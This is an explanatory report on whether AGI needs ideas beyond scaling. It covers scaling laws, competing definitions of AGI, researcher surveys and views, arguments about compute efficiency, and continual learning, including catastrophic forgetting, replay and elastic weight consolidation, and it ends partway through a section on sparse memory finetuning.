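# What AGI may need beyond scaling, and whether the ideas already exist

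## What scaling is, what AGI means, and what counts as a missing idea

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that could do most of the cognitive work people do, rather than one task such as chess or translation. For most of this decade the leading laboratories have pursued it mainly by scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power ("compute") and, more recently, also letting a trained model use more compute on each answer. This has worked far better than most researchers expected in 2020. Many of them still think AGI will need something that today's models lack and that scaling alone will not supply. Whether they are right depends on what scaling does to a model, what AGI means, and how new an idea must be to count as missing.

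### How developers build a frontier model

The strongest models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit acts on the next. Training adjusts these weights. Most leading models share one design, the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism picks out the parts of the input most relevant to what the model is processing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages by which developers turn such a network into a product.

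In pretraining, the first stage, developers gather and filter an enormous body of text, images and audio, cut the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and have the model repeatedly predict the next token. After each batch of predictions, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips in its largest training run so far, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The result of pretraining is a foundation model, which developers can adapt to many tasks.

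Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it on worked examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and a reward signal strengthens whatever succeeded. The reward may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs. Post-training used to take little compute compared with pretraining, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes elaborate post-training pipelines that have begun to match or exceed pretraining in compute. "Scaling" therefore now includes expanding post-training as well as pretraining.

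After training, a model's weights stay fixed, even if it talks with millions of people in a day. Information from a conversation stays in the model's context, the text it is currently working from, and is lost when that context is cleared. Developers release updates and connect models to databases of recent facts, but a model does not change its own weights as it works.

Two other methods improve performance without changing the weights. One is test-time compute, where the model writes out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers. The other is software around the model, often called scaffolding or a harness, which gives it a web browser, a place to run code, or a file for notes. A model that plans and acts through such tools is called an agent.

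### The scaling law

Pretraining reduces a model's loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a large text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

Loss falls along a regular curve as training compute grows. *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) uses the simplest form of that curve, which with a positive exponent reads:

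L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here C is the compute used in training, counted in arithmetic operations. The same compute can train a large model on little data or a small one on a lot, and L(C) is the lowest loss that any configuration reaches with that much compute. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes. *Fast and Simplex* (2025) notes that researchers often read E as the entropy, or built-in unpredictability, of natural language. The remaining term, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. A sets its size, and α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

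If α = 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), which cuts it by about 11%. The next tenfold increase cuts the remainder by another 11%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^20 times the compute, roughly a millionfold increase. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade, and at that pace a millionfold increase takes ten years. The total loss falls by a smaller percentage. If E were 1.7 and the reducible loss 0.5, ten times the compute would lower the total from 2.20 to about 2.15.

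These figures are very sensitive to α, which is hard to estimate. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refitted the curve of loss against model size for six models in the public Pythia series, once with the irreducible term and once without it. The two exponents differed by nearly a factor of two. If the true exponent in the example were 0.10 rather than 0.05, halving the reducible loss would take about a thousand times the compute instead of a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the law as a local empirical fit that holds over large but finite ranges and has different slopes in different experimental settings. The law also assumes a sensible balance between model size and data, and researchers corrected the recommended balance in 2022.

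Better methods can also move the curve. According to *Fast and Simplex*, most modelling and optimisation techniques in the literature change the curve's offset but not its exponent. Such a technique gives a one-time improvement, after which each tenfold increase in compute cuts reducible loss by the same proportion as before.

### Why lower loss is not the same as a new ability

The formula predicts only loss. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, was 117 times the size of its predecessor GPT-2, and its loss was about what the earlier curve had predicted. But GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, and the curve gave no indication of that. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by GPT-3, argued that simple networks at sufficient scale might be enough to produce AGI. It also noted that the standard benchmark figures would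 not have led anyone to expect such a large qualitative change. This complicates the arguments on both sides of the scaling debate, since an ability that is absent today may appear with the next increase in scale, but a smooth loss curve does not guarantee that any particular ability will.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 test tasks from an earlier study. As pretraining loss fell, performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, scattered, or showed no trend. The pattern for a given task could also change with the set-up. Results on a test of common-sense questions were erratic in one research group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's. Some of the disorder is an artefact, since one task looked trendless only because the models tested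 on it covered too narrow a range of loss.

There is also good evidence that pretraining loss does track capability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025), who found that the two correspond across changes of scale and architecture, provided the pretraining data stay the same. The two findings are compatible. Models trained on the same data have roughly equal ability at equal loss, but the next fall in loss won't necessarily bring a particular hoped-for ability. The loss also doesn't measure some abilities. It is calculated for a model with fixed weights on a fixed body of text, so it is little help in judging whether a system could learn a new job over several months and retain it.

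### What AGI means in 2026

The term AGI goes back to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, and Shane Legg coined it again independently in 2001. It now has several meanings, and a system can be close to AGI under one and well short of it under another.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen (2026) quotes this definition in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, a report on the launch of GPT-6 Astra. The company said that Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. Fried reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to judge. On this definition, a missing idea is whatever a system still needs in order to do paid work unaided. A gap in its cognitive abilities would not matter if it could do the work anyway.

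A second family of definitions compares a system's cognitive faculties with a person's, one by one. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties, including learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. It proposes testing a system on each faculty against a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system below the sample's median on even one faculty has what the paper calls a significant weakness. Nobody can yet measure all ten, because several faculties, including learning, have few good tests.

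*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at a well-educated adult and adds up scores for ten abilities, each worth 10%. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep acquiring and retaining new information. Because the score is a sum, a system that was perfect at everything else but could store no lasting memories would score 90% and look nearly finished, whereas on the DeepMind test it would have a serious defect. Hendrycks and colleagues say they measure human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and they leave out physical skills.

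A third definition is based on how well a system learns rather than what it already knows. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests systems on unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from machines, and it calls the result a major milestone. It does not call Astra AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, have closed, deterministic rules.

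Efficiency also depends on when one starts counting. ARC Prize counts actions inside the new game. The AI researcher Joscha Bach, whom Musser interviewed for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, also counts everything the model read beforehand, and says a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the whole internet. By contrast, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived when machines began to have language, so in his view generality is no longer missing.

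The Astra result also makes it hard to say where the model ends and the software around it begins. In ARC Prize's standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, Astra's best score was 62.7%. With the same weights, but with OpenAI's own features for preserving its reasoning between steps and compressing long histories, its best score was 99.9%. So part of what looks like a missing ability can be due to the software, and Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system for much the same reason.

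In this report, AGI means an AI that matches a typical human across most cognitive tasks, unless a source defines it otherwise. A model that can prove hard theorems can still fall short of this definition if it cannot learn a job while doing it.

### Evolutions, paradigm shifts and roadblocks

If something is missing, it still matters a great deal whether the remedy adds to present methods or replaces them. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind distinguish the two as evolutions of the paradigm and paradigm shifts. An evolution adds to today's large pretrained transformers while keeping their basic design and training. Examples include near-unlimited context, continual learning (learning after training without losing what came before) and training agents to make sound decisions in interactive environments. Large research communities already work on these with frontier-scale models, and the group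 expects that some of them will be necessary for human-level AGI. A paradigm shift replaces the architecture or the way of learning. It might mean networks that signal in pulses, as brain cells do, running on special hardware, or pretraining by reinforcement learning instead of prediction. The group thinks such shifts are most likely to come once the evolutions reach their limits, and that forecasting them is close to impossible.

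The line is blurry in places. Genewein and colleagues discuss Mamba, a design without the transformer's attention mechanism, among the evolutions, though a model built wholly on it would no longer be a transformer. They also list robust internal world models (a system's own predictions of how its environment will change) as an evolution, but explicit representations of world models as a possible shift. They classify an idea partly by how many people are already working on it at scale. A stricter test is whether the basic design and training survive, which determines how much a laboratory would have to rebuild.

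A minor roadblock is a gap that known methods, or modest extensions of them, could close within a few years. A major roadblock is a gap that requires either an idea nobody has yet found or a paradigm shift. Most evolutions address minor roadblocks, but an addition that leaves the transformer in place may still depend on an undiscovered idea, in which case the roadblock is major. A roadblock that requires a paradigm shift is major even if somebody published the replacement years ago, because the field would have to rebuild around it.

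The hard cases lie in between. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, use three grades: ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024, and a paradigm shift on the scale of the pretrained transformer. They judge that ordinary engineering can probably close all but one of the gaps between current AI and the Hendrycks definition, which Khoja helped to write. The exception is continual learning, which they think needs a standard breakthrough and probably not a paradigm shift. Whether that makes it a minor or a major roadblock depends on whether the breakthrough means making a known method work or finding a new one, and their grading doesn't distinguish the two.

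### The four claims

The view that scaling is necessary but not enough, and that the missing ideas may already exist in the literature, combines four claims, each of which can be wrong independently of the others.

1. Scaling is necessary. This would be false if some better method reached AGI with the compute and data of several years ago.
2. Scaling is insufficient. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that the present recipe falls short of human-level AGI. The claim would be false if larger runs of that recipe closed the remaining gaps by themselves.
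3. The missing ideas may already be published. A paper that demonstrates an idea on a small model is weak support here, since the idea also has to work in a large one.
4. The expense of large runs makes the right combination slow to find. Ten optional ideas, each either in or out, make 1,024 possible recipes, and no laboratory can give each of them months on 100,000 chips.

The fourth claim depends mostly on the third. If the ideas already exist, the delay is mostly the time it takes to find the right combination, and cheaper or better-chosen experiments would shorten it. But if a crucial idea does not exist yet, a laboratory could test every combination of the known ones and still not have AGI.

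## Whether scaling is necessary and whether it is enough

Every AI system that comes near AGI on any definition has used an enormous amount of compute. That is good evidence that scaling works, but weaker evidence that AGI requires it, because nobody has put comparable effort into methods that use less compute. Whether scaling is also enough depends on how capable systems will become if the present trend continues, and on what researchers now count as scaling.

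### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

In 2019 Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, published an essay called "The Bitter Lesson", which looked back over seventy years of AI research. Sutton observed that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped for a while, but then a more general method that made better use of growing computing power overtook them. He named two such methods, search and learning.

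Genewein and colleagues put the argument more abstractly. They describe learning as a search through possible models and planning as a search through possible futures, so more compute allows more search and therefore more intelligence. They also give the main objection, that brute-force search fails in nearly every domain that isn't a toy, including chess. A chess position allows roughly 35 legal moves, so looking ten moves ahead means examining nearly three quadrillion lines of play, and each further move multiplies that by 35. Strong programs win because they discard most lines early and estimate how good a position is without playing it out. The bitter lesson is therefore best read as advice on which methods to pursue, not as an estimate of how much compute AGI needs.

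The scaling hypothesis is a bolder claim, that scaling is enough. *The Scaling Hypothesis* defines it as the view that intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms, applied to diverse experience at a scale that was out of reach in 2020. In the mechanism the essay proposes, a large network contains a huge number of overlapping sub-models, and the ones that memorise are the easiest to learn. Early in training, a sub-model that has memorised some sums will do well. But the training text contains far more sums than any sub-model can store, so eventually the simplest sub-model that predicts them all is one that has learned a procedure for adding. The essay extends this to learning itself. If the text contains enough small puzzles that each follow their own rule, the simplest way to predict them is a general procedure for picking up rules. The essay cites a similar pattern in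 game-playing agents. Those trained on hundreds of levels mastered them and got worse at others, while those trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen.

The essay estimated that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million and urged laboratories to go 100 to 1,000 times further. It predicted that few organisations would change course, let alone start a race, but they did both. At the fourfold annual growth that Genewein and colleagues report, the largest training runs of 2026 would use about 4,000 times the compute of the largest in 2020. Laboratories have therefore tried the increase in scale that the essay proposed, although they also changed their methods along the way.

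### Whether AGI could need far less data or compute

John Carmack, the game programmer who founded the AGI company Keen Technologies, bases his argument on how little data a one-year-old has seen. Twelve waking hours a day for a year come to about 16 million seconds. At five megabits a second, the data rate of ordinary streamed video, that is about ten terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. A child who hears 10,000 words a day hears fewer than four million in the year.

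The comparison with a language model depends heavily on the unit. Genewein and colleagues mention filtered text collections of three trillion tokens. That is nearly a million times as many words as the child hears, but at about four bytes per token it comes to twelve terabytes, about the same as the child's video. Most of the video repeats from one frame to the next, so the byte count probably overstates how much information the child receives. Still, the child's advantage is less clear than it looks from the word count.

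A one-year-old is also not an AGI. Carmack's argument further assumes that the child already has the learning method that will carry it to adult competence, and that evolution did not supply too much of the child's knowledge in advance. A convincing demonstration would be a machine that starts without human text, has about a year of experience, and then picks up new tasks as readily as a toddler. Even that would show only that AGI doesn't need huge amounts of data. It might still need huge amounts of compute, because a learner can partly make up for scarce data by computing more on each example.

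Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, questions the need for compute. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* treats the human brain's computation as an upper bound on what human-level AGI requires, since the brain is a working example. Estimates of that computation span several powers of ten. At 10^15 operations a second, a figure used here for illustration, a brain performs about 6 × 10^23 operations in twenty years. *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives GPT-3's training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10^23 operations. On these figures, a brain-like algorithm could develop an adult mind with about twice GPT-3's training compute. Byrnes's own guess is far lower. He expects that one gaming graphics card could both train and run a human-level AGI, with a thousandth of the compute that language models were using in 2022.

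Byrnes's reason is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million repeating units with roughly the same layout. He thinks it starts out more or less random and learns nearly everything it does. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, so it can't specify much of what an adult knows, only a fairly compact way of learning. People used that same way of learning, unmodified, to get from living on the savannah to building rockets. Byrnes thinks language models lack it and owe nearly all their power to imitating human text, which quickly brings them to the level of existing knowledge but gives them little means of going beyond it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will invent one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, and he doubts that a language model would do the same if its training text contained no grammar. He also points out that a curve of performance against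 compute describes one particular algorithm. Transformers and the recurrent networks they displaced already follow different curves, so today's curves can't be used to predict how a very different learner would perform.

Byrnes's view of language models has become harder to defend since he stated it in 2025. Genewein and colleagues list 2026 results including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), reported that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof. The models could not have found these results by imitating existing text, because the text did not contain them. Byrnes could reply that the models used vast compute in fields where proofs can be checked,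 and that starting and running a company is different.

The claim about the brain is more robust, but it shows only that an efficient algorithm exists, not that anyone will find it soon or that the first version will be efficient. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortex's layers do, and the simulations based on them are toy models. If somebody found the right outline but the first version needed a thousand times the brain's compute, the owners of the largest data centres would reach AGI first, and scaling would have been necessary in practice, though not in principle. Evolution also built the brain in small steps that were each useful, which suggests that parts of the method might first appear as improvements to existing systems. Byrnes doubts this because he thinks the cortex is the part that matters and that AI researchers already use versions of the other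 parts. To win the argument, he would need a small brain-like learner that does something language models cannot and keeps its advantage as it grows.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year, mostly through many small improvements. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 700 in six years. Laboratories have still increased their spending by about 2.5 times a year, while cheaper hardware gives them about 1.5 times more compute for the same money. Together, the three trends increase what the paper calls effective compute roughly tenfold a year. Because algorithms improved while laboratories were also using far more compute, it is hard to tell from the record how little compute would have been enough.

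### A rising index and a change of method

The best single measure of progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models trained to make good use of test-time compute), the best score has risen at a nearly constant rate of 14 points a year.

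Progress did not stall in 2025 or 2026, and the line shows no sign of levelling off. Epoch fitted it to models released up to June 2026. Extended to 12 November, it predicts a score of 168, with a 90% chance that the next leading model would score between 164.5 and 174.1. Epoch's brief of 11 November 2026 reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which is at the very top of that range and about five months ahead of the central prediction.

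The cause of the rise is much less clear. Among models without this kind of reasoning, the best score rose by only 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. If the best score overall had kept rising at that rate, it would have reached about 146 in November 2026. GPT-5 mini, a small model, already had that score in August 2025.

Two of Epoch's entries come close to isolating the cause. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, both built on the same pretrained model. The main difference was that R1 had much more reinforcement learning, which taught it to reason at length. V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7, and their 90% intervals do not overlap. A change in post-training, with no larger pretraining run, therefore raised the score by about as much as a year of progress on the older line. But this is only one pair of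 models, and the two yearly rates are not a controlled comparison. Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so nobody can see how much two more years of the older recipe would have improved scores.

Because "scaling" now covers reinforcement learning and test-time compute as well as pretraining, both sides can claim the same progress. People who expected scaling to keep working can cite the 14 points a year and the vast data centres behind it. People who expected next-token prediction to fall short can cite the 6 points and the steepening of the curve when developers changed how they trained the models. Both sides have the facts right, but they disagree about whether teaching a model to reason by trial and error counts as scaling or as one of the missing ideas.

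We can isolate the effect of scaling by holding the training method fixed and adding only compute. For the methods of 2023, the gain was probably less than 6 points a year, because developers were also improving their data and post-training during those years. For the methods of 2026, we don't yet know. If the next few increases in compute yield smaller gains and another change of method then restores the pace, Epoch's graph will show continued success, but the critics will see the same result as vindication.

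The index also has no score that marks AGI and, like pretraining loss, it doesn't measure whether a model could learn a job over several months. The trend can also continue only if scaling remains possible. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality human text later this decade. They expect that models may be able to generate good training data through simulation and interaction. But training on a model's own output can also degrade it, and they do not know whether stronger models will avoid that problem. They suggest that the main question may be whether anyone can sustain scaling for long enough, more than whether scaling would be enough.

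### The theoretical case for large-scale prediction

Benchmarks can't say where the present approach ends. Genewein and colleagues try to get at this from the other direction, by starting with a mathematical description of the most intelligent agent possible and asking whether today's methods could approach it. Two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, had earlier proposed a measure of general intelligence, which one can write as

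Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

π is an agent and μ is an environment together with a goal. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simpler environments count for more, so one that takes 10 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 20. The sum runs over every environment a computer could in principle simulate.

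Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI gets the highest possible score on this measure. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world, starts with the weights above, and updates them by Bayes's rule as observations come in. It picks the action with the highest expected future reward under the current weights. No real computer can run AIXI, because no program can compute the weights exactly.

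Prediction links AIXI to language models. Most of AIXI's difficulty lies in predicting what will happen next, and researchers have shown that in principle the predictor can handle most of the agent's task. A network can learn to predict in nearly the same way as AIXI if it trains on enough different sequences. Suppose each training sequence comes from a coin with an unknown bias, and all biases are equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, the prediction with the lowest average loss is that the next toss will be heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). A network that minimises its loss on many such sequences has to learn this rule. If it then sees three heads in four tosses of a new coin, it will infer that the next toss will be heads with probability two thirds, without any change to its weights.

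Internet text contains traces of a vast number of processes more complicated than coin flips. On this view, pretraining on it is a limited approximation to AIXI's universal predictor, and adding planning and search gives an approximation to the whole AIXI agent. Genewein and colleagues conclude that the current paradigm could go beyond human level without hitting a fundamental theoretical barrier.

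They call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". The argument assumes a network that is flexible enough and a training method good enough to find the right weights. It also gives no useful bound on the compute required, and brute-force approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing compute for each steady gain in intelligence. AIXI also keeps updating its beliefs for as long as it runs, and the paper says that the fair comparison is with a transformer plus its training algorithm, not with the finished model that customers use. Most importantly, the "current paradigm" in the conclusion includes active research on continual learning and on agents with world models. The theory therefore suggests that AGI may be reachable within that broad paradigm, but not that scaling up today's methods will be enough.

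The chapter on embodied AI in AAAI (2025), a panel report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, makes a different objection. It argues that a system which only reads text or watches video cannot learn how to act for itself, because it mostly learns which things occur together, whereas a system that acts can test what causes what. Genewein and colleagues partly agree, and note that a system that watches somebody else's decisions can miss causal information that a decision-maker needs. The objection is strongest against pretraining alone, because reinforcement learning already lets models act and see the results, although usually in settings much simpler than the real world.

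### What researchers think

The best-known figure against the view that scaling is enough comes from the same AAAI report. Its survey drew 475 respondents, and 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. That phrase covers every current approach, not only language models. Respondents also had to decide for themselves what counts as current, and whether a modest addition to today's methods would still be "scaling up".

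The 76% figure probably comes from fewer than 475 people, because respondents could choose which topics to answer: 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% took those on embodied AI. If between a third and a half answered the questions on AGI, the 76% is a share of roughly 160 to 240 researchers. Two thirds of all respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, so the sample includes few of the people who train the largest models. Respondents may therefore know less about unreleased systems, but they may also have less stake in those systems' success.

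The survey's age is a bigger problem. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as the first reasoning models were appearing. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would come from symbolic AI, the older tradition of explicit rules and logic. But by autumn 2026 large neural networks were proving research-level theorems. Many of them used symbolic software to check the proofs, so the estimate had some basis, but the networks did most of the reasoning. Respondents who underestimated how well neural networks could reason may also have underestimated their potential to reach AGI.

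The panel's specific complaints have held up better than the percentage. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists them as trouble with long-term planning, no continual learning, no structured memory of particular events, and weaknesses in causal reasoning and in dealing with the physical world. Genewein and colleagues, who had seen the results of autumn 2026, still name continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as clear limits. They also report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current recipe is not enough, though this is a judgement from inside a leading laboratory and they cite no survey for it. But the recipe they mean already includes reinforcement learning, long reasoning, retrieval and tools, so their claim is stronger than the one the AAAI respondents were judging and is better evidence about the position today.

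Leaders of the field mostly hold views between the extremes. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, said in March 2025 that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI, and he later left Meta to build systems based on world models. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that the years from 2020 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, now with very large computers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that laboratories should push scaling as far as it will go, because it would be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. He guessed that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed.

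In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says Hassabis, Sutskever and LeCun have all given up on scaling. That seems fair to LeCun but too strong for Hassabis. Marcus has argued since 2022 that scaling would not lead to AGI. He wrote this piece in about March 2026, after Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he would bet on another architecture "as big of a gain as transformers [were] to LSTMs" (a kind of recurrent network that transformers displaced). Fourteen months earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

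Marcus reads the remark as a concession, but in the words he quotes, Altman said only that a much better architecture probably exists and is worth looking for, not that AGI requires it. Marcus also cites Elon Musk's admission that xAI was "not built right" and a delay to a Meta model as signs that insiders are losing faith, though a badly organised company or a late product can have many causes besides the limits of scaling.

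These statements all predate GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's claim that it likely marks the onset of AGI. That claim doesn't necessarily contradict what Altman said in the spring, because OpenAI defines AGI in economic terms, and a system could meet that definition even if its makers still hope to replace its architecture.

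## Learning after training: continual learning and lasting memory

Continual learning appears on nearly every list of what today's models lack. Khoja and Hiscott judged it the one gap that ordinary engineering probably won't close. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said it "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*). Researchers have published plenty of methods, but they have tested the ones that change a model's weights mostly on small models. The best-known commercial systems rely on methods that leave the weights unchanged.

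### Why a released model does not improve at its job

A released model's weights stay fixed, so new information can affect it only as text in its context. Suppose an agent spends a day working out how a company's billing software fits together. If somebody clears the context without saving notes, the agent will have to work it out again the next day.

*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay of November 2025, describes how DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II, where its win rate eventually stopped rising. Some leading players suspected that the league was small enough for the same people to meet AlphaStar repeatedly and learn how to beat it, while AlphaStar could not learn from them. This explanation is only a conjecture, and the mathematical results of 2026 have refuted the essay's broader claim that language models produce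 no new ideas. But customers and competitors also change, so a skill that was good enough at release may not remain so.

A larger model would know more from the start and might need to learn less on the job, but the big world hypothesis implies a limit to this. It holds that the world is always bigger than the agent, so no fixed set of weights stays best for long. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, made the idea precise by placing the agent inside the world it has to predict. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that change by a simple rule and can in principle run any computer program. An agent there would be a finite patch of the grid. The rest of the grid is always larger than the patch, so the agent can't hold a complete model of it.

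They then scored simulated agents on how much continued learning reduced their prediction error, compared with an agent that had stopped learning. Deep networks with nonlinear units, the kind that language models use, struggled to sustain this advantage, whereas deep linear networks sustained it and did better as they grew. So a network may lose some of its ability to learn, as well as forgetting what it has learned. But the set-up rewards an agent for seeking out new things to learn, so it doesn't show how much learning an ordinary job needs. It also doesn't show whether the learning has to happen in the weights, since notes can also change what an agent does next.

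### How new training erases old skills

The obvious remedy is to keep training the model after release. A model with only two weights, w₁ and w₂, can show what goes wrong. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs.

Task A asks for an output of 2 when both inputs are 1. Both weights start at 0 and affect the error equally, so training raises both to 1, and the model gets task A right. Task B asks for an output of 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. The second weight has no effect here, so training changes only the first, from 1 to 3. The model now gets task B right, but on task A it gives 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

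The model could do both tasks perfectly with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, so the tasks don't conflict. Training on task B missed this solution because nothing in task B's data showed that raising w₁ would spoil the model's performance on task A. Researchers have known about this effect, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989.

This happens in large models too. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Luo and colleagues on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters (weights). As the models were trained on more tasks, they lost domain knowledge, reasoning ability and reading comprehension, and the larger models in this range lost more. However, Zheng and colleagues, also cited in the survey, found that a model that gets worse at an old task may still have the underlying knowledge and have only stopped applying it to that task. Freezing the lowest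 layers during the new training largely prevents this.

### Replaying old data and protecting old weights

The simplest fix is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the two-weight model, training on both tasks together gives weights of 3 and −1, because any change that spoils task A now adds to the training error. Of the large-scale replay results that Hou and colleagues report, the strongest is by Ibrahim and colleagues, who trained models of 405 million and 10 billion parameters on new bodies of text. They raised the learning rate again at the start and replayed a small amount of the original data. The models learned the new text, and their performance on the old text hardly fell. OpenAI had used a related method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, mixing pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning.

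Replay suits a developer who updates a model every few months and still has the old data, but it works much less well for a model that learns from its work every day. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a model has to rehearse an ever larger stock of experience. It would also have to rehearse what it learned in each earlier stage of training, such as how to follow instructions.

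Sometimes old data are no longer available. Bosch's factory machines, for example, produce more sensor readings than the company can keep. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) tested continual-learning methods on Bosch maintenance data from 25 product configurations introduced over five years. The methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. So continual learning is already useful in a narrow prediction task where the inputs and the goal stay much the same.

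Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2017, does without the old data. It records which weights mattered for task A and penalises changes to them while the model learns task B:

L(w) = L_B(w) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

L_B is the loss on task B, and wᵢ* is the value of weight i after training on task A. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the model's predictions on task A depend on that weight. λ sets how important task A is relative to task B.

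In the two-weight model, both weights matter equally for task A, so F₁ = F₂ = 1. If L_B is half the squared error and λ = 1, the total loss is lowest at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The model then gives 3 instead of 2 on task A, and 2 instead of 3 on task B. It is off by 1 on each task, even though other weights would solve both. This happens because the penalty treats each weight separately, so it penalizes raising w₁ even when lowering w₂ by the same amount would leave task A unharmed. A penalty that accounted for every pair of weights would find the solution, but for a billion weights it would need about a billion billion numbers.

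Researchers have more recently found that some kinds of training keep a model close to its old behaviour without any explicit penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues, whose work Hou and colleagues summarise, found that forgetting depends on how far the model's output probabilities on the new task move from their old values. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, so it tends to settle on the successful approach closest to what it already did. Training on answers written by somebody else can move it much further. This may partly explain why laboratories can add so much reinforcement learning without destroying what the model learned in pretraining, although reinforcement learning only slows forgetting and doesn't rule it out.

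### Changing only the weights a new fact needs

Forgetting happens because tasks share weights. If the two-weight model had a third weight that was active only on task B, it could learn task B by changing only that weight, without affecting its performance on task A. Lin and colleagues at Meta built a language model that works somewhat like this.

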